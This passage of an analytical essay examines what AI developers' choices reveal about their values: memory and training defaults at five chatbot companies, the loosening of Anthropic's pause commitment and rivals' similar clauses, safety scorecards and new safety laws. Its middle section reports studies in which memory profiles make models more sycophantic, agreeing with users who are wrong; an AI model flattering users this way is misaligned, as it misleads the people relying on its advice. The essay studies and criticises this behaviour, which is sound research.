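Canadian Lawyer reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI may have cared less about the two uses, or it may have agreed with the Pentagon that the law already covered them. It had also just seen Anthropic punished for refusing, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of what it values than Anthropic's refusal is of what Anthropic values.

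## What do memory and data defaults show?

Most users rarely run into a controversial refusal, but the defaults for what a chatbot remembers and what its developer does with conversations affect every user.

### How chatbot memory works

By itself, a language model retains nothing between conversations. A memory feature stores text about the user and gives it to the model along with a new question. In the simplest version, which Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues describe in *PersistBench* (2026), the product adds all its notes about the user to the question and the model answers the combined text. If the notes include that the user is vegetarian, the model should leave out meat when asked for dinner ideas.

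According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. The model usually added a fact only when given a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember an upcoming trip to Singapore. A year later, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. The 2026 version works in the background to keep a summary of the user up to date, so after the trip, a note about going to Singapore becomes one about having been there. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation and, on paid plans, can also search old chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

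Memory is different from storing chats and from training on them. A company stores transcripts so that users can reread them and staff can investigate abuse. Memory carries part of a transcript into later conversations with the same user. Training changes the model that everyone uses. A user can delete a remembered fact, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that their data will remain in models already trained on it and in training runs under way.

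Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Claude's earlier memory system deleted memories that came from a deleted conversation, but the current one keeps them until the user deletes them separately. Anthropic may have had a technical reason for the change, but a user who wants Claude to forget something now has to delete it in two places.

### Why defaults matter

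*The Power of Suggestion* (2001) is the classic field study of defaults. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had required employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan. In April 1998 it began enrolling new employees automatically unless they declined. Participation was 86% among employees hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired in the year before it. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that hardly any earlier employees had chosen.

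A developer that knows users tend to keep default settings can expect to get most users' conversations if training is on by default, and few if it is off. A developer that turns it on may want the data, or it may believe that most people would choose that setting if they thought about it.

The second explanation is more plausible for memory than for training. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but a user who contributes their chats to training gets almost nothing in return, because the next model will be about as good without those chats. Some people would contribute anyway, to help others, but a company that expected most people to do so could ask them first.

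### The defaults at five companies

The table gives the defaults for personal accounts. The ChatGPT and Claude entries come mainly from the two companies' help pages, including OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Most of the Gemini and Meta AI entries come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers the companies' policies as of May 2025. The Grok entries come from xAI's 2025 terms and announcements. Older entries carry a date.

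| | Memory | Training on chats | Retention | Advertising | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On outside the EU (mid-2025) | On, with an opt-out | No fixed limit (May 2025) | US tests on the cheaper plans since early 2026 | From age 13; parents can manage memory on linked accounts |
| Claude | On since March 2026, except for sensitive topics | On since autumn 2025, with an opt-out | Up to 5 years for training; deleted chats go within 30 days | None | Adults only (2025) |
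| Gemini | On since August 2025 | On (May 2025) | 18 months; 3 years for chats that staff review (May 2025) | Google said it didn't use chats for ads (2025) | Training on teenagers' chats only if they opt in (May 2025) |
| Meta AI | Personalises replies (May 2025) | On, with no clear opt-out (May 2025) | No fixed limit (May 2025) | Uses chats to choose ads since December 2025 | From age 13, with no separate rule on training (May 2025) |
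| Grok | Available since April 2025, except in the EU and UK | On, with an opt-out (2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days (2025) | Plans for ads in answers (2025) | From age 13 with a parent's permission (2025) |

The companies differ least on training and most on advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. It excluded subjects such as health, religion and politics, but users could opt out only by not using the chatbot. One would expect this policy from a company that depends on advertising. It is also better evidence of Meta's priorities than a memory default, because Meta gains much more from it than users do.

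In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test showing advertisements to American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It planned to match the ads to the current conversation, but promised to let users turn personalisation off and not to sell conversations to advertisers. ChatGPT already had memory, so the memory default is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to sell advertising. But turning memory off by default might now reduce OpenAI's advertising revenue too, so keeping it on will be harder to interpret.

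Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. It also promises on a help page that it won't build profiles of people or market to them using the personal data in its training material. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would.

### Training on consumers' chats

King and colleagues studied six American members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, including privacy policies, the narrower policies linked from them, and help pages, and recorded what each company disclosed about its use of chats. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that four appeared to include children's chats. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot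 because Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training.

The study is better evidence of what companies' policies allow them to do than of what they actually do, since a company may reserve the right to use data that it never uses. The differences between the policies are more revealing. Microsoft said that it removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training, and that it didn't train on the chats of logged-in users under 18. If one large developer can offer these protections, the others probably could too.

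Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, so it would have been an exception if the study had come out a few months earlier. That month, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training on their chats if they wanted to keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business, government or education customers.

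Anthropic's new policy changed the default for users who didn't say whether their chats could be used for training. Anthropic presented the policy as giving users a choice, but they already had one. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that the old policy allowed training only if users had enabled it, while the new one allowed it unless they had disabled it. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the option was already on when a new user signed up. Anthropic did ask existing users directly instead of changing their settings unannounced, but a company with no stake in the answer could have left both options unselected.

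Anthropic said the chat data would help it detect misuse and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The first reason fits its safety mission directly, and the second also helps it sell Claude. If Anthropic had wanted only the first benefit, it could have used the chats solely for its safety systems. It already has a narrower rule like this for conversations flagged for safety review. *Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic may use those conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, whatever training setting the user has chosen.

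The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic came to value having more training data over asking for permission first. It is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, because its bet on staying at the frontier would justify the change just as well as an interest in revenue would.

### What business customers get

Business customers usually get better privacy terms than consumers. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default. Anthropic leaves memory off for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which consumers have to ask for privacy that businesses get automatically.

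Both companies train on consumers' conversations by default, most likely because consumers have little bargaining power. A business customer's lawyers read the terms before it buys hundreds of subscriptions, and will often refuse to let a supplier train on its confidential documents, whereas a single consumer who objects can only opt out or leave. The default isn't a technical necessity, since both companies can evidently run a chatbot without training on a customer's conversations. Nor is it simply what people give in exchange for a free product, since Anthropic applies the same default to Pro and Max subscribers as to free users.

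Businesses may also need stricter defaults because they have legal duties to their clients and patients. A hospital would insist on them for this reason. But people also tell chatbots about their own illnesses, and on a personal account the developer may train on the same facts unless the user opts out.

As memory came to cover more of people's lives and work, Anthropic's default settings for it became less cautious for individuals and more cautious for organisations. When memory first reached Pro and Max subscribers in October 2025, they had to turn it on themselves, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. By March 2026, it was on by default for all users, according to a Syracuse University guide. Under the older system, Enterprise organisations had permission for memory switched on by default, and an owner could turn it off. Under the new one, an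 owner has to switch it on first.

One consumer default doesn't fit this pattern. Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion or politics unless the user asks, and it never saves criminal history or immigration status. Individual users had little power to demand this, and it makes Claude's memory less useful, so it is some evidence that Anthropic cares about their privacy. But the list overlaps heavily with the information that California's privacy law treats as sensitive, so Anthropic may also have been thinking of regulators.

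### What Europeans get

A second comparison, between regions, helps separate what companies want from what the law makes them do. In mid-2025, BGR reported that ChatGPT's saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU, where they were off. xAI excluded the EU and the UK when it introduced memory for Grok, and Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea when it began using AI chats to choose advertisements.

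The EU's data protection law requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data that each purpose needs. A company that turns memory off by default in Europe is probably obeying that law or avoiding a dispute over what it means. Differences in demand are unlikely to explain the gap between European and American defaults, since Europeans probably dislike repeating themselves as much as Americans do. The company has more freedom in the United States, so its default there is better evidence of its own preferences.

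European law hasn't had the same effect on training. King and colleagues found that every company that referred to the EU law in its policies justified its data collection by "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. Wheeler noted that Anthropic's new policy claimed a legitimate interest in making sure AI has a positive effect on society. A company that relies on this ground in Europe has chosen not to ask for consent, even though the law there puts more pressure on it to ask.

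### Do users want memory?

Companies defend the memory default by arguing that it saves people effort. OpenAI's example is an underwater photographer who asks which flash equipment to buy. With memory, ChatGPT uses its stored record of the photographer's camera to recommend a specific product instead of giving a general guide to compatible parts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* makes a similar case for letting Claude remember a gluten allergy when it plans meals.

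These are real benefits, but neither announcement gives the share of users who turn memory off. A low figure wouldn't show that users want memory, because most of the employees in Madrian and Shea's study kept a default that almost nobody had chosen before. A company could learn more by starting half of its new users with memory on and half with it off. If 5% of the first group turned it off and 30% of the second turned it on, most people with a preference would want memory. If the figures were 5% and 2%, most users would be leaving the setting alone, and more of those with a preference would want memory off.

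Anthropic has run a rough version of this test, since it has offered memory both off and on by default. It presumably knows how many Pro and Max subscribers turned memory on when it was off by default, and how many turned it off once it was on by default. OpenAI has less to compare, but it did respect earlier choices when it extended memory to past conversations in April 2025. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* promised that people who had already opted out would stay opted out. A company that wanted memory on regardless of users' preferences could have used the new feature as an excuse to reset everyone's choice.

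### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

Memory also gives a model more information about what the user would like to hear. OpenAI said memory may have worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, and researchers have since measured the effect in other models.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that person was at fault.

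Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The rate for GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly. With the full conversations instead of a profile, the first three models' rates rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

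Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta found a smaller effect with a stricter measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

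Part of the problem is what memory systems save. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users who defended a mistaken belief or an immoral choice in conversation with an assistant. They later asked a model about the same subject, giving it either the full transcript or notes made by one of three commercial memory systems. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, it switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time with the transcript and 18.1% to 41.2% of the time with the notes, depending on the memory system. On science and medical questions, the highest figure was 3.7%.

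Bensal and colleagues concluded that the notes tended to keep the user's opinion and leave out the assistant's objections to it. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the worst system's average rate across the models fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Notes about a user who was right also helped models correct 72–87% of their own mistakes on moral questions. The study did not test the memory systems built into ChatGPT or Claude, which may save different things.

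*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found a larger effect on factual questions. Adding a mistaken memory before a question raised the sycophancy rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 24.3% to 52.3%, the largest increase among the three models in that test.

Pulipaka and colleagues reported a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models, but this doesn't measure how often memory causes sycophancy in everyday use. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic.

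Their experiments on prevention are more relevant to what developers value. When they let models see only memories closely related to the question, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to use helpful memories properly 97% of the time, up from 20%. A developer using this filter would have to decide how much usefulness to give up for franker answers. Bensal and colleagues found a remedy with a smaller tradeoff: saving the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange. Both versions reduced sycophancy and matched or beat existing systems at recalling facts.

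OpenAI says that when it improves memory, it measures whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information current. A model could do well on all three and still agree with everything the user believes. OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for sycophancy before launches, and may do so with memory on, but its account of good memory covers only usefulness. Anthropic mentions safeguards and evaluations for Claude's memory without describing them. The tiny increase for Claude 4.6 Opus suggests that a developer can keep memory and avoid most of the added flattery, at least in a model that rarely flatters to begin with.

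## Do written safety commitments hold when keeping them is costly?

Unlike a default setting, which takes effect the day a company chooses it, a safety framework mostly covers situations that haven't happened yet. A developer can therefore write a strict framework while giving up almost nothing, and learn later what following it requires. Like other signals, the framework becomes informative only when the developer has to give something up to follow it.

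How much outsiders learn depends on the price. The probabilities in this table are again invented.

| What the lab does | Probability if safety-first | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise that costs two days | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Breaks a promise that costs two days | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Keeps a promise that costs six months | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Breaks a promise that costs six months | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

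Outsiders learn almost nothing about a lab's values when it keeps a safety commitment that requires little sacrifice. Breaking such a commitment looks worse than breaking a demanding one, because even a cautious lab might have a good reason not to delay a release by six months. A lab can also avoid having to keep or break a commitment by rewriting it before it falls due.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

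Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, treats this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

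The promises that fell due in the first year were easy to keep, and Anthropic missed a few of them. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its October 2024 admission that it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months. Missing an easy deadline is a bad sign, but outsiders would probably never have known about the delay if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

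Anthropic also said, in a footnote to the October 2024 version, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So 16 months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the promise already depended partly on what rivals did.

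### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic had a more demanding commitment to meet when it was preparing to launch Claude Opus 4. The company couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons. Under its policy, a model with that ability needed ASL-3 protections, which included classifiers to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Such classifiers use computing power and sometimes block honest users. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper from earlier that year, reported that one version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model.

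Anthropic activated the protections when it launched the model on 22 May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid its commitment could have used that uncertainty to conclude that the model was below the threshold. The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would make a moderate sacrifice to keep its word, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would make a large one. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced the safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it still had a product to sell.

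Anthropic had also slightly narrowed the promise eight days before the launch. Its ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee trying to steal them. Anthropic publicly recorded the change and called it minor. The old wording may have been stricter than its writers intended, but the timing suggests that Anthropic either couldn't meet the original standard by the launch date or didn't want to wait until it could.

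### Dropping the pause commitment

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching thresholds that would impose much greater burdens on it if crossed. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

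Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. The new version separates the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more demanding set that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic attributed the change to problems it had not expected in 2023. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one did little to convince governments or other companies to act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considered its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic spoke more bluntly about rivals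 to the press. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a company statement citing "heightened competition", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it will delay until it can contain the risk as well as they do. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when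 a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, a freedom it would also have without a policy. Six weeks after dropping the commitment, it used this freedom, or something close to it, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. A developer can therefore be more or less cautious than its written promises suggest.

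The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to obtain an outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic must also maintain a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". By 2 April it had met two of these goals, including launching a set of ambitious security research projects. Launching projects is easier than finishing them, so meeting this goal is weak evidence of how Anthropic will treat harder goals. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

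### Would pausing alone reduce risk?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

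Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first lab to build a certain powerful system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 10% chance if it is careless. If one lab of each kind races and each is equally likely to win, the risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. If the careful lab pauses, the careless one wins and the risk is 10%, so racing looks safer.

But a close race may also make both labs hurry. If it multiplies each lab's risk by *k*, the total becomes 6*k*%, and pausing is safer whenever *k* is above 10/6, or about 1.67. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages further loosening. That would be a reason to think *k* is large. Nobody knows the value of *k*, and the example also leaves out the chance that one company's pause would persuade other companies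 or a government to act.

Anthropic already had rivals when it wrote the 2023 policy. It explains the February 2026 decision by saying it had hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the hardest thresholds arrived. Either the promise had always depended on this hope, which many readers of the policy would not have realised, or Anthropic became less willing to keep it as doing so meant giving up more. Both possibilities fit the decision equally well.

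They differ, though, in what they predict about Anthropic's politics. A company that would pause if everyone else had to can be expected to work hard for rules that bind everyone. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a moral version of this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology because others will build it anyway has an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances.

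Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed California's AI safety law, SB 53, before the legislature passed it, but a draft federal bill that leaked from the company in 2026 would have overridden much of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a competing proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) pointed out that in June both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a global slowdown in the same two weeks that they released new flagship models and filed to go public. Someone who accepts the argument against pausing alone will see no contradiction, but a company that only wanted to look responsible could have done the same.

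### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar exception before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

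OpenAI explained the clause as a response to changing conditions in the industry. The clause is easier to defend than a general right to change the rules, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI made the announcement and whether the rival's system was as dangerous as OpenAI said. But it also gives developers some control over each other's standards. If two labs have such clauses, a third lab's reckless launch could lead both to loosen their rules.

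The clause is weak evidence of OpenAI's values until OpenAI uses it. The framework's other requirements have burdened the company more, including by delaying GPT-6 Astra.

When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before the right protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as more precise testing. Because it could take those other steps instead, it was never strictly required to pause. In the February 2025 version, it added that some protections would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This applies especially to security, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's.

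By February 2026, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. They may have copied one another's reasoning, or each may have found that it didn't want to accept the disadvantage alone. Either way, these documents don't show how much a developer would sacrifice for safety, because they leave open what it would do when the sacrifice would be greatest.

### Scoring companies on their promises

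In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, covering safety before release, security and public trust. Apple signed the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Strong protection for weights is expensive, so the result may reflect a reluctance to pay for it. But a company might also keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and because the scores are based on disclosure, it could score as low as a company that is careless about security. The commitments were also loosely worded. The first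 seven signatories promised only to cover models more powerful than the industry frontier of July 2023, so a company could argue that a particular model was exempt.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range.

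In the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the controls they need.

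The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A company loses little by banning military work when no military is offering it a contract. The reversals show that the companies weren't willing to keep the bans once they had more to lose, although Anthropic did later give up its Pentagon business to keep two narrower limits.

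Companies get no extra credit in scores like these for keeping a difficult promise. Suppose two companies each keep six of eight equally weighted promises. One breaks the two that would have delayed a launch, and the other fails to publish two minor reports. Both score 75%, but the first has revealed far more about what it puts ahead of safety. A score also can't show whether a company would have done the same thing without the promise.

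### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

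The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts Anthropic's branding with its conduct. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) lists the specific charges, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's response to the company's safety critics in general, which didn't mention the statement. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This restates Anthropic's original bet but doesn't address the pause commitment. Anthropic had given some evidence for the bet in February, when it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks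 within months of its own. But if a strict policy can start a race to the top, loosening that policy may slow the race.

The signatories' word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced in a long post in which it admitted what had failed. The word fits the May 2025 footnote better. The dispute over the word "safe" is harder to settle, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the joint highest grade in December 2025, but that grade was only a C+, so it is compatible with *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which the institute published 11 months later.

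The condemnation affects how people should read future editions of the index. The institute's chair and president signed the statement, as did David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two academics who graded companies for the index in 2025. Their earlier grades may have been fair, and experts who study a company closely are likely to form opinions about it. But if Anthropic's grade falls in the next edition, readers will have to check whether the evidence changed or only the graders' view of it.

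### Breaking, revising and reinterpreting a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments in February, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. Whether they were right depends on what counts as breaking a commitment.

A developer breaks a commitment when the situation the commitment covers arises and the developer doesn't do what it promised. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 was a small example. A broken commitment shows that the developer chose to avoid a known sacrifice rather than keep its promise. It may also reflect incompetence, since a company can miss a deadline it meant to meet.

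A developer openly revises a commitment when it changes the text before acting against it and announces the change. Anthropic did this in February 2026. It had always reserved the right to update the policy, and by its own account it had never reached the point where it had to pause. The revision shows that Anthropic expected the promise to require more sacrifice than it was willing to make, or to do less good than it had thought. It also shows that Anthropic preferred public criticism to leaving in place a promise it didn't expect to honour. People who had relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it, lost about as much as they would have if Anthropic had broken it.

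Reinterpretation is harder to detect, because the developer keeps the text but reads it in a way that allows what it wants to do. Google may have done this when it described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental while the model card was late. A clearer example came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

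OpenAI may have been describing its original intention accurately. It could have shown this by clarifying the text before it had a model that the stricter reading would have delayed. An interpretation that a developer adopts only when the alternative would delay a release is weak evidence of what it originally meant, though it is some evidence of what the developer wants now.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

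Governments have begun to require safety frameworks like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first wrote voluntarily. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken one such law, California's SB 53, as well as its own framework.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
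| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; following the code is one way to comply |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

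SB 53 lets a large developer choose most of what goes into its framework but requires it to follow what it wrote. The developer must not make materially false statements about how it is following the framework. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore revise its commitments openly, and a revision like Anthropic's would be lawful.

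Legal enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. Prosecutors can enforce a precise commitment more easily than a vague one, so a developer can lower its legal risk by changing "we will" to "we may". Anthropic has also separated its legal duties from its voluntary ones by addressing SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework and still describing its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If courts accept the separation, the company could depart from the policy without breaking its legal duty to follow the framework, though misleading the public about the policy could still be illegal.

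The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares in November, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decisions, but the EU's 3% fine could. Signing the EU code was optional, so the companies' choices are somewhat informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so by refusing it gave up a convenient way to show that it complies.

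Once these laws require a developer to keep a promise, keeping it is weaker evidence that the developer cares about safety, just as withholding a model is weaker evidence when the developer was pressured to do so. Commitments that go beyond the legal minimum become better evidence by comparison.

Enforcement has barely begun. OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's complaint and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now also face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state obtains OpenAI's internal records through the case, they may show how staff judged the risk before the attack, which no framework or score has shown.

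## Which artifacts are the most reliable evidence?

Internal records like those California may obtain from OpenAI would be valuable because staff wrote them to do their jobs, without trying to persuade outsiders. An artifact's intended audience is one of five things that affect how much it can show about a developer's values:

- Cost of faking: how much a developer with different priorities would have to give up to produce the same artifact.
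- Audience: whether the developer made it for outsiders to see.
- Closeness: whether it helps to determine a model's training or launch, or only describes them.
- Rival explanations: how many other motives, constraints or accidents could have produced it.
- Checking: whether outsiders can see it and confirm that it is accurate.

The table gives each artifact 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, with more points for better evidence.

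| Artifact | Costly to fake | Not made for outsiders | Close to training or launch | Few rival explanations | Easy to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that gave up a large gain | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
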